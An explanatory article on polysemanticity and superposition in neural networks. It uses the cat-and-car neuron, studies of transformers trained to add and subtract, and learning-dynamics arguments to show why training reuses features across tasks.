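# Polysemantic features in neural networks: how one part of a network comes to serve two tasks

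## What it means for a neuron or a direction to be polysemantic

A part of a neural network is polysemantic when it carries signals for more than one thing. The term comes from linguistics, where a polysemous word such as "bank" has several meanings. A single unit in an image classifier may activate for both cats and cars, and a larger part of a network that does arithmetic may produce the digits of both sums and differences. Some polysemanticity arises from the way networks learn. When a network that can already add learns to subtract, training can adjust the parts that did the adding until they handle both operations. Researchers study polysemanticity in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers.

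### Neurons, directions and tasks

A neural network is made of layers of neurons. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from other units and outputs one number. That number is the neuron's activation. In the usual design, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors.

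The activations of a layer with *m* neurons form a list of *m* numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. The value along a direction of length one is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by the direction's weight for that neuron. A single neuron's axis is the direction that puts all the weight on that neuron.

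A feature is a property of the input, or a quantity computed from it, that the network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a curve or whether two digits add up to ten or more. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature without committing to any. They nevertheless adopted a specific picture of how networks store features, in which each feature has its own direction and a layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the current value of its feature.

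Most language models today are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single digits) and keep a list of activations for each token position. Two kinds of component do most of the computation. An attention head brings information from other positions to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer uses a hidden layer of neurons to transform the information already at a position. Both add their output to a running total for the position, called the residual stream, which later components take as input. A node is a component at one token position, and a circuit is the set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out a task.

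Researchers often study circuits using ablation and activation patching. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by replacing its activation with an average, and measure what fails. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and observe how the output changes.

A task is a kind of question with its own rule for the right answer, such as adding two numbers or naming the animal in a picture. In multitask training, one network learns several tasks using some or all of the same weights. In one of the two usual arrangements, the tasks share the early layers but have separate output layers, so the network answers for every task at once and the user reads the relevant output. In the other, the tasks share the whole network, including the output layer, and a signal in the input shows which task to do. *Understanding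 Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) uses the second arrangement, with the plus or minus sign in the question as the signal.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that this neuron, which they label 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Their evidence came from feature visualization, which alters a meaningless image step by step to make a chosen neuron activate more strongly. The resulting pictures contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

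Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret, and much of interpretability consists of reading weights. If one neuron detects wheels and a neuron in the next layer detects cars, a large positive weight between them means that wheels are evidence for a car. If each neuron instead has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 possible connections, as Olah and colleagues point out, and nobody can consider these one at a time. Some may matter to the network's behaviour while others are accidents that later layers cancel out, but all 25 share the same weight.

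Other image models have neurons that look just as odd. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several that Dreyer and colleagues found in the classifier ResNet50 in 2024. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, another for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and a third for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so part of this apparent mixture may be a single visual feature with two English names.

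The same doubt now applies to the cat-and-car neuron. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 essay and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its classic examples. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says he believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Chris Potts of Stanford University replied that the post is little more than a hunch. A synthetic image of a bare V could help test the two readings, because it should activate a V-shape detector but need not activate a neuron with separate cat and car functions. Olah and colleagues used similar images to check neurons that detect curves, which fired for drawn curves in the expected orientation and weakly or not at all for straight lines and sharp corners.

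If the V-shape reading is right, 4e:55 responds to a single feature and was never polysemantic. It is still a good example of the idea, and it also shows how much whether inputs seem unrelated depends on what the observer thought to look for.

### Rotating the features

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network keeps those features perfectly separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, shows this with a rotation.

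A layer of two neurons can store two features, "cat" and "car". In the simplest arrangement, the first neuron's activation is the value of cat and the second's is the value of car. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes the cat direction (0.71, 0.71) and the car direction (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The activations then change as follows.

| Features present | Neurons before rotation | Neurons after rotation | Value read along cat direction | Value read along car direction |
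|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| car only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 |

After the rotation, both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for cars, while the second's rises for both. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, since 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so a reading along either one returns exactly one feature and neither direction is polysemantic. Rotating the axes back by 45 degrees restores the original arrangement.

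This is harmless only as long as no nonlinear function acts on the neurons one at a time. If the rotated activations pass through a ReLU, the −0.71 becomes 0. A car feature of strength 2 then gives the pair (0, 1.41), and so do a cat and a car of strength 1 each, so later layers can no longer tell these inputs apart. As a result, there is some pressure during training to align features with neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the network's behavior. There is therefore little reason to expect a single axis of the residual stream to have a meaning of its own.

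### Superposition

A direction becomes polysemantic when reading along it picks up more than one feature, and it must happen to some feature directions once a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Put three features in them, at angles of 120 degrees to one another, and a reading along the first feature's direction gives

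*f*₁ − ½*f*₂ − ½*f*₃

where the *f*s are the values of the three features. The two unwanted terms are interference. No rotation removes them, because a rotation leaves the angles between the directions as they were. As Shi and colleagues work out, a ReLU can still rescue the arrangement for features that are never negative. If only one feature is present, the readings along the other two directions come out negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and all three values are exactly right. If all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel, and the layer looks just as it would on an empty input. The scheme works well for features that seldom occur together.

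In superposition, a network stores features along overlapping directions from which later layers can still read them. Elhage and colleagues define it as storing more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the directions to overlap and one decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Under that definition, even two features in a wide layer could be in superposition.

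Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, because when a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotated layer, both neurons are polysemantic even though the feature directions do not overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, accordingly describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

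### Three ways to serve two purposes

What a part of a network computes matters more than the geometry in explaining how that part comes to serve two tasks. There are three cases, and they are easy to confuse because they can all look alike from outside.

Two tasks may use the same number, which is then a shared quantity. In subtraction, a borrow is the 1 that a column of digits may have to give up to the column on its right. One network that Quirke and colleagues examined reads the borrow along nearly the same direction whether the answer is positive or negative. Because both kinds of subtraction use the same quantity, a strict observer might say this is not polysemantic.

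A component may instead produce co-computed outputs, meaning a different quantity for each task from the same inputs. For example, in a network that both adds and subtracts, one attention head can take the digits 7 and 4 and output both the final digit of 7 + 4, which is 1, and the result of 7 − 4, which is 3. Later components then select the one the task requires.

Finally, a neuron may mix unrelated features, as the cat-and-car neuron does according to its original interpretation. No computation links the two features. They share a neuron either because sharing lets the network store more features or by an accident of training.

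Ablation alone often can't show whether two tasks use the same number or two different numbers that the network computes in the same place. Removing the component harms performance on both tasks in either case.

### How far the word stretches

Writers disagree about which of these cases count as polysemantic. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues use "polysemantic" only for features that respond to multiple *unrelated* properties of the input. They use a wider term, "multifaceted", for anything that responds to several different cases, including a neuron that detects dog heads whether they face left or right. By that definition, the adding and subtracting head would hardly count as polysemantic, since addition and subtraction are very closely related. Quirke and colleagues still call such nodes polysemantic, and they consider the reuse natural because each operation maps a pair of digits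 to a single digit.

Barez and colleagues require only that the two concepts be distinct, but they also require the neuron to be strongly active for both, and interventions on those activations to change the behaviour associated with each. A neuron that activates for boars but has no effect on the network's output about boars would not meet these requirements.

"Unrelated" and "distinct" both leave room for judgement. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The unit has one feature if the observer thinks in terms of mammals and two if the observer thinks in terms of species, so the paper does not fix a formal definition. Ambiguous words cause a similar problem in language models. Some neurons fire for every sense of such a word, and a researcher who sorts inputs by meaning will score them as polysemantic.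 According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), these neurons mostly encode the word's form, which is a single feature, and should not count as evidence of superposition.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about a password-cracking program and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the program is John the Ripper). That makes it closer to a shared quantity than to the cat-and-car neuron, though a list of the inputs that activate it would not show this.

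## An addition network that learns to subtract

Arithmetic is a good subject for studying reuse because anyone can write down what a correct method has to compute. A researcher who finds a component that handles the digits 7 and 4 can check whether it computes what their sum or their difference requires. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained small transformers to add, copied the weights of an addition network into a new network, and trained the new network to subtract as well. They then recorded which of the old parts ended up working on both operations. They have revised the paper several times, changing its title and counts. The number of trained networks, for example, has grown from 21 to 46.

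### Adding from left to right

The project began with a network that could only add and made predictable mistakes. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. Each digit is a token, so the network receives 54321+77779= as twelve tokens and then outputs the digits of 132100 one at a time, from left to right. It was trained on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible questions and answers new ones with low error, so it can't be relying on memorised answers.

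People add from right to left because a carry from one column can change the next. The network has to output the leftmost digit first, before any of the columns that might send a carry there. Quirke and Barez found that the network computes each answer digit separately. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Another head works out whether the hundreds digits add up to ten or more, to exactly nine, or to less. The third head works out whether the tens digits add up to ten or more. The MLP layer then combines these results into the answer digit. The results have ten, three and two possible values, so a lookup table with 60 entries would be enough, although Quirke and Barez did not directly test whether the MLP layer works like one.

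Ablation supports this division of labour among the heads. On questions without carries, removing the head that adds the digits raised the network's loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Loss rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Giving all ten digits equal probability would produce a loss of about 2.3, so without its adding head the network does worse than guessing at random.

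The network uses only the two columns to the right when working out a carry, so it can fail when the carry starts further away. It can answer 45 + 55 = 100, but it is unreliable on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, where the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts three columns to the right, in the units, and passes through the tens and the hundreds.

### Carries that depend on other carries

To fix this, Quirke, Neo and Barez gave their networks two or three layers and added many more long carries to the training data. Random questions contain few long carries because only 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to nine, so four given columns all do so in about one of every 10,000 questions. With the extra examples, most of the networks reached above 99.999% accuracy on numbers of 5 to 15 digits after less than an hour of training, and they solve problems such as 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003.

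The paper breaks addition into sub-tasks and gives each a short name. SA, the digit sum, is the last digit of the sum of the two digits in a column. ST is a carry with three possible values. If the two digits sum to ten or more, the column always sends a carry to the left. If they sum to eight or less, it never does. If they sum to exactly nine, it sends a carry only when it receives one from the right.

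To resolve the uncertain cases, the network has to combine columns. Write *T*ₙ for the three-valued carry of column *n*, counting from zero at the right, and *V*ₙ for the resolved carry, which says whether column *n* really does send a 1 to the left. Then

*V*ₙ = *T*ₙ if *T*ₙ is certain, and *V*ₙ = *V*ₙ₋₁ if the digits add up to nine.

The units column receives no carry, so a sum of nine there does not produce one. Each answer digit is SA plus the resolved carry from the column to its right, again dropping any ten. The calculation for 445 + 555 is as follows.

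| Column | Digits | SA | ST | Resolved carry out | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5, 5 | 0 | certain carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4, 5 | 9 | depends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5 | 9 | depends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0, 0 | 0 | certainly none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The one-layer network uses nothing it computes before the equals sign, but networks with more layers do part of this work earlier. In a two-layer network for five-digit addition, one node computes ST for the hundreds as soon as the network has read the hundreds digit of the second number, and at the next token another node does the same for the tens. At the units digit, a third node combines the units and the tens into a resolved carry out of the tens column. Ablating this third node harms the four highest digits of the answer but not the two lowest, which don't depend on that carry. So even a network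 that only adds has a shared quantity, a carry that helps determine four digits.

Two other kinds of evidence support these labels. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, shows that the outputs of the ST nodes form three clusters that match the three values. Activation patching shows that the values affect the answer. For example, one node near the end of the answer responds when the units digits produce a carry, and patching it changes the tens digit of the answer by 1.

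The network learned a messier method than the one in the table. When it reaches the hundreds digit of the answer, it has already computed the exact carry from the tens column and could use it. Patching showed that it instead computes a rough carry from the tens digits alone and uses the exact one only where the two disagree. The rough carry is right about 90% of the time, so the network probably learned it first and later added a correction without removing the rough version.

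The 46 networks differ in random seed, number of layers, length of the numbers and operations learned. The accurate ones share the same overall circuit, but the job each head does varies between networks.

### What subtraction requires

Subtraction questions can have positive or negative answers. When the answer is negative, the network has to output a minus sign followed by the digits of the second number minus the first. The same pair of digits can therefore lead to three different answer digits. A 7 above a 4 in the units column gives a 1 in 57 + 14 = 71, a 3 in 57 − 14 = 43 and a 7 in 17 − 54 = −37.

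Quirke and colleagues call the digit difference MD when the answer is positive and ND when it is negative. Each column also has a borrow for each class, MB and NB. For the digits 7 and 4, in that order, the sub-tasks have these values:

| Sub-task | What it computes | Value for 7 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SA | last digit of 7 + 4 | 1 |
| MD | 7 − 4, plus ten if the result is below zero | 3 |
| ND | 4 − 7, plus ten if the result is below zero | 7 |
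| ST | whether the column sends a carry when adding | certain carry |
| MB | whether the column needs a borrow when the answer is positive | no |
| NB | whether the column needs a borrow when the answer is negative | yes |

SA, MD and ND each assign one of ten digits to each of the 100 possible pairs. MD and ND contain the same information, since they add up to ten unless both are zero. SA contains different information. The pairs (7, 4) and (8, 5) both have a difference of 3, but their sums end in 1 and 3, so a component that encoded only the difference could not supply the sum.

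Borrows work much like carries, and they also have a three-valued version. Assuming the answer is positive, a column certainly needs a borrow when its first digit is smaller than its second, and doesn't need one when the first digit is larger. When the digits are equal, the column needs a borrow only if the column to its right needs one. In 1000 − 1, the units column borrows from the tens digit, which is 0 and must borrow from the hundreds digit, which is also 0 and must borrow from the thousands. Equal digits in subtraction correspond to a sum of nine in addition, and each occurs in 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The rule for resolving the uncertain cases is the same as for carries, apart from the comparison made in each column.

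### Copying the addition weights

Quirke and colleagues took a trained six-digit addition network with two layers and three heads per layer, and copied its weights into the first two layers and first three heads of a new network with three layers and four heads per layer. The remaining weights were untrained. They put the copied weights in the early layers because they expected this to encourage reuse. They then trained all the weights on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition questions. Without the addition questions, forgetting how to add would not have increased the training loss.

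They then ablated each node and recorded which classes of question the network began to get wrong. In the network for which they give full counts, 96 nodes matter to at least some questions. They had inserted 48 nodes from the addition network.

| Class of question | Nodes that matter to it | Inserted nodes that matter to it | Share of the 48 inserted nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 88% |
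| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 83% |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 60% |

If 42 of the 48 inserted nodes matter to addition and 40 matter to subtraction with a positive answer, at least 34 must matter to both. According to a map of a similar network with 98 useful nodes, 39 of the 48 inserted nodes serve two or three classes. Subtraction with a negative answer depends on fewer inserted nodes, but also on fewer nodes altogether. For either kind of subtraction, slightly more than half of the nodes used came from the addition network.

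Addition also came to use new nodes. It now depends on 19 nodes that did not come from the old network, and six of the inserted nodes no longer matter to it. Training therefore changed the adding circuit rather than just attaching a subtracting circuit to it.

These counts overstate the number of separate cases of reuse, because they include the same components several times. The addition network has only eight components, three heads and an MLP in each of two layers, and all 48 inserted nodes are those components at different token positions. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so when training changes a head to handle subtraction in the units column, it also changes that head for the tens and hundreds.

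The nodes that had computed SA in the addition network compute SA, MD and ND in the mixed one. In a sample six-digit network, a single first-layer head computes all three for one column after another. Some of the carry nodes also adapted, though less evenly. Another first-layer head in the same network handles the carry and both borrows for the units and the tens, but only the carry and the borrow for negative answers for the hundreds.

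The adding heads may have had to change for the network to subtract, because 7 + 4 equals 4 + 7 but 7 − 4 does not equal 4 − 7. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads from the tokens it attends to. If a head in the first layer gives two digits equal weight, its output is nearly the same whichever digit comes first. This works for addition, but to subtract, the network has to weight the digits unequally or use a second head. Some of the addition networks already used two heads per column for SA, while others used one.

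### With and without a head start

Mixed networks that Quirke and colleagues trained from scratch also have nodes that serve both addition and subtraction. These networks had no working addition circuit to build on at the start, and they could have kept the two operations apart as they learned them together. The reuse therefore doesn't depend on the copied weights.

The new network doesn't need to be larger than the old one either. Quirke's public collection of these networks, *QuantaMaths*, includes a six-digit mixed network with only two layers and three heads, the same size as the addition network in the transfer experiment. Like the other mixed networks, it started from addition weights. It made no errors on addition and five errors per million questions on subtraction. Because it had no extra layer or head to hold a separate subtraction circuit, the two tasks almost had to share parts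 of the network. Quirke also published files with the weights that list which tokens each head attends to, which answer digits each node affects, and which sub-task each node performs according to experiments, so other researchers can check the labels node by node.

Quirke and colleagues also tried to protect the old weights during training. In one method, they copied the original attention heads back into the network every 100 training steps. In another, they copied back both the heads and the MLP layers. They wrote that only the unrestricted method, which let every weight change, quickly produced a network that was accurate at both operations, and concluded that the other two restricted learning too much. Their table supports this conclusion for only one of the two restricted methods. The networks below all handle six-digit numbers and trained for 40,000 steps.

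| How training began and proceeded | Layers and heads | Addition errors per million | Subtraction errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| From addition weights, free to change (first seed) | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| From addition weights, free to change (second seed) | 3 and 4 | 3 | 2 |
| From addition weights, heads copied back | 4 and 4 | 3 | 8 |
| From addition weights, heads and MLP layers copied back | 4 and 3 | 17 | 3,120 |

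Copying back the heads alone barely reduced accuracy. The network made eight errors per million, slightly more than the unrestricted networks, but the difference between the two seeds shows that gaps this small can arise by chance. Copying back the MLP layers as well raised the subtraction errors to about 0.3% of questions.

One explanation is that the old heads already provided most of what subtraction needs and the MLP layers had to learn to use it. The table can't establish this, because the restricted networks had four layers and the addition network had only two, so subtraction could have relied on new heads in the additional layers. A restricted network with no extra layers or heads would be a better test.

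### Choosing among the answers

If one head serves all three classes of question, something else must determine whether the digits 7 and 4 lead to a 1, a 3 or a 7. The necessary information is in two tokens, the operator in the question and the sign at the start of the answer. In a subtraction question, the sign shows which kind of subtraction it is, and the model can use it because a transformer's input includes the tokens it has already output.

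In the sample six-digit network, one head in the first layer attends to both of these tokens at the positions where the network computes the answer digits. The other heads in that layer attend to the digits. A final combiner, which all three classes share, combines the two kinds of information to produce the answer digit.

The network first has to work out the sign of the answer, by comparing the two numbers from left to right to find the first column in which they differ. This comparison uses nearly the same information as the borrow, since the first number is smaller than the second exactly when its leftmost column would have to borrow. In an earlier version of the paper, Quirke and colleagues report finding nodes for the comparison and nodes for the three-valued borrow in every mixed network they had examined by then. Usually the same node did both. The networks also learned a cruder method,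 in which reading an 8 or a 9 as the first digit of the question already makes a positive answer more likely. When this guess is wrong, later components have to override it.

Quirke and colleagues tested the selection step by activation patching. They took activations from an addition question and put them into the network while it was working on a subtraction question. The output changed from the subtraction answer to the addition digit 96% of the time. Experimenters can therefore switch the network's operation partway through a calculation by locating and replacing the activations it depends on.

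The researchers found no single "operator direction" that switched the network between subtraction and addition. If a network stored the operator as one feature with its own direction, changing the value along that direction should turn differences into sums and leave everything else alone. The information about the operator may occupy several directions, or it may already be mixed with information about the digits by the time the combiner uses it. In either case, the simplest explanation, that the network stores a sum and a difference and uses one switch to choose between them, is wrong or at least incomplete.

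### Carries and borrows have different directions

The directions for carries and borrows are easier to interpret. Quirke and colleagues measured how closely these directions align using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The borrow directions for positive and negative answers have a cosine of about 0.9 (26 degrees). The borrow and carry directions have a cosine of 0.21 (78 degrees).

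The two kinds of subtraction use nearly the same quantity, while carries and borrows are largely separate despite their similar rules. When a carry node adapts to subtraction, it produces a second signal along a mostly different direction rather than just reusing the carry signal. The node is polysemantic, but a component that reads along the carry direction picks up only about a fifth of the borrow.

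The cosines therefore distinguish a node that supplies one borrow to both kinds of subtraction from a node that supplies a carry to addition and a borrow to subtraction. The reuse table counts both cases the same way.

### Are all three answers present on every question?

An earlier version of the paper proposes that an adapted head used for SA, MD and ND has no information about the class of the question, so it outputs all three possible answers every time and later components select one. On this account, a network working on 57 − 14 also computes the units digit of 57 + 14, which is 1, but does not use it.

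The reuse table doesn't establish this. It shows that removing a node causes errors in each class of question. A node that somehow received the operator and computed only the sum for additions and only the difference for subtractions would produce the same table.

For heads in the first layer, though, the design of a transformer makes that alternative unlikely, because no earlier component could have passed them information about the operator. If such a head attends only to the two digits, its output depends on those digits, its position and the token at that position. That token affects only how much weight each digit gets. If those weights are the same, the head must output the same thing for 7 + 4 as for 7 − 4. Whatever this head contributes to subtraction is therefore present during addition too.

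But the head could just be passing on both digits in a form that later components can use, rather than outputting three finished answers. These descriptions are similar, because you can work out the digits from the full sum and difference, and vice versa. For example, if the sum is 11 and the difference is 3, the digits are half of 11 + 3, which is 7, and half of 11 − 3, which is 4. The main question is where the network carries out the remaining steps, such as dropping the ten from 11 or turning −3 into 7.

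The digits 2 and 9 have the same three answer digits as 7 and 4. Both pairs have a sum ending in 1, a difference of 3 and a reversed difference of 7, borrowing a ten where needed. A head that outputs only these answer digits should therefore give the same output for both pairs, so different outputs would suggest that it passes on the original digits.

The answer affects how to classify the head. If the head outputs a sum and two differences, it is a good example of co-computed outputs. If it only passes on the two digits, it supplies a shared quantity, and most of the polysemantic computation happens in the MLP layers. Copying back the old heads had a mild effect, which fits the second reading slightly better, though the doubt about the extra layers still applies.

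The patching result is of limited help. If the replaced activations contained information about the operator but not the digits, the network must have been able to obtain the sum from what it had already computed for the subtraction question. If they also contained information about the digits, the patch could have supplied the sum. Without a separate operator direction to change, it is hard to patch the operator alone. Other experiments on the same networks keep or restore chosen groups of nodes to test whether those nodes are enough to produce an answer, as well as whether the network needs them.

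Quirke and colleagues found nodes that serve both operations in networks trained from several random seeds, with and without copied weights, but the results on selection come from a single seed. These networks differ in which heads they use for a given job, so another seed might combine the operator and the digits differently. The networks are also all very small and only add and subtract numbers of a fixed length, with one token for each digit, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic alongside thousands of other tasks and has far more room to keep operations apart.

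## Why training reuses a feature instead of building a new one

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. Training commonly reuses features, even though this procedure has no separate step for deciding whether to adapt an old feature or build a new one. Reuse is common because features that already work improve performance on a new task sooner, one shared neuron needs smaller weights than two separate ones, and a shared feature is trained on the data from every task that uses it.

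### The head start

A small calculation shows the advantage of an existing feature. Its numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a trained network. Suppose that a hidden unit has learned to compute *w·x* for task 1, where *x* is the list of inputs and *w* the list of the unit's input weights. Task 2 needs *v·x*. Both *w* and *v* have length one, and the cosine between them is 0.8, which is an angle of 37 degrees. The units are linear, the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and training reduces half the mean squared error. If *a* is the weight from the old unit to the output for task 2, then gradient descent in very small steps gives

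d*a*/d*t* = *w·v* − *a* = 0.8 − *a*

The weight *a* starts at zero and at once grows at a rate of 0.8.

A fresh unit has to learn its input weights and its output weight together. Suppose both have size 0.001 at the start and the input weights already point along *v*. Call the two sizes *s* and *b*. While they are small,

d*s*/d*t* = *b* and d*b*/d*t* = *s*

Each grows at a rate equal to the other's size, so both grow as 0.001*e*ᵗ and take about ln(1000), or 6.9, time units to approach full size. The table shows how much each unit would contribute to task 2 if it were the only one learning and *w* stayed fixed. The old unit levels off at 0.8 and the fresh one at 1.

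| Time | Old unit | Fresh unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.000007 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 6.9 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With *w* fixed, the old unit can remove at most 64% of the squared error on task 2. The remaining error then turns *w* towards *v*, which creates errors on task 1 that pull it back. If the two tasks count equally, *w* settles halfway between its old direction and *v*, about 18 degrees from each, and 10% of each task's original squared error remains. A new unit can still remove this remainder, but it now has less error to learn from, so it grows at a rate of 0.45 instead of 1 and needs about 15 time units instead of 6.9.

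The new unit eventually grows and learns the difference between the two directions. Task 1 uses this difference with one sign, and task 2 uses it with the opposite sign. Both units therefore end up serving both tasks, even though there were enough units for each task to have its own.

The theory of deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function, supports the main steps of this argument. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) shows that the time a network needs to learn one component of a task is inversely proportional to the strength of that component's correlation between input and output. A fresh unit therefore learns more slowly when the remaining error is smaller. The formulas assume starting weights chosen to simplify the math, but they closely match simulations that start from small random weights.

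Random starting weights delay a new unit further, because they must first turn towards a useful direction. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) reports this lag and finds that it is longer in deeper networks. It also gives a growth equation for any number of layers. With two hidden layers and every weight on the path starting at 0.001, the equation implies a wait of about 1,000 time units, compared with 6.9 for one hidden layer.

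The head start depends on fresh units being nearly useless at first. If the fresh unit in the example started at size 0.5, it would need only ln(2), or about 0.7, time units. Having many fresh units also shrinks the head start. A thousand of size 0.001, all pointing the right way, would together need about half as long as one.

### Shared pathways learn faster

The head start can't explain why networks that learn two tasks together from scratch also share parts, as the adding and subtracting networks did. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes a process that could explain this. The paper's networks have *M* kinds of input and *M* kinds of output, and each pairing of an input kind with an output kind is a task. One task might be to recognise pictures rotated by 30 degrees and give the answer in the third of several codes. The networks are linear except for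 gates, which switch whole pathways on or off depending on the task.

Such a network could solve each task through a private pathway or send many tasks through the same hidden layer. Every task that uses a pathway helps change its weights, so if *P* of the *M*² tasks pass through a pathway, its hidden weights grow at a rate proportional to *P*/*M*². With ten kinds of input and ten of output, the hidden weights on a pathway shared by all 100 tasks grow 100 times as fast as those on a private pathway, and the weights before and after them grow ten times as fast. In what Saxe and colleagues call a race, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the private ones have grown, leaving them little to learn from.

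The networks learned a hidden layer that represents what the input is, with no information about which kind of input it came from. This is an especially clear example of a shared quantity. It also let the networks do tasks they had not been trained on. Once training covered about 40% of the pairings, performance on the rest was almost as good as on the trained ones. The same threshold appeared with real images, both for handwritten digits with 10,000 tasks and for small photographs with 1,600.

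This worked only when the initial weights were small. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained pairings just as well, but developed a separate representation for each kind of input and failed on new pairings. These experiments also favour sharing more than most real cases would, because the researchers chose the gates and all the tasks had the same underlying rule. Addition and subtraction, by contrast, need to produce different digits from the same pair.

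### Weight decay makes sharing cheaper

Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When two tasks need the same function of the input, this penalty favours sharing one feature over building a second.

Let *p* and *q* be the lengths of a ReLU neuron's input and output weight vectors. Doubling the input weights and halving the output weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so the neuron's effect depends on the two lengths only through their product *pq*. For a given product, the L2 penalty on these weights, ½(*p*² + *q*²), is lowest when *p* = *q*, where it equals *pq*.

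Suppose two tasks each need the same neuron's function at strength 1, and a neuron's penalty is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. Two separate neurons each have a penalty of 1, for a total of 2. A shared neuron has one output weight for each task. If its input weights have length 1, its output weights are (1, 1), which have length √(1² + 1²) = √2, so its penalty is √2, or about 1.41. For 100 tasks, the total penalty would be 100 with separate neurons and 10 with a shared one.

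The advantage of reuse is proportionally larger when the second task needs the function only weakly. Adding an output weight of 0.1 to a neuron that already has one of strength 1 raises the weight penalty from 1 to √1.01, an increase of about 0.005. A new neuron would add 0.1, or 20 times as much.

Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. If two neurons have sufficiently similar input weights and serve different outputs, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the sum of the error and the penalty. The error may rise slightly, but the penalty falls by more. How similar the neurons must be depends on the data and the strength of the penalty.

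Shenouda and colleagues also trained three networks, each with 150 hidden neurons and three outputs, on 50 examples. The network trained with weight decay ended with 5 active neurons, which all three outputs used. The one trained with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights ended with 85, and the one trained with no penalty ended with 130. The answers in the training data came from a random network with 5 neurons, so a solution with 5 shared neurons existed. Training took two million steps to reach it, which suggests that weight decay acts slowly compared with the head start.

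Feature reuse may not require explicit weight decay. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, use the same square-root cost to approximate the bias of gradient descent when it starts from small weights. They found that when a second task needed features similar but not identical to those of the first, ReLU networks benefited from training on the first task beforehand but not from training on both at once. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to the one needed is therefore more useful when it is learned beforehand than when the two tasks are learned together.

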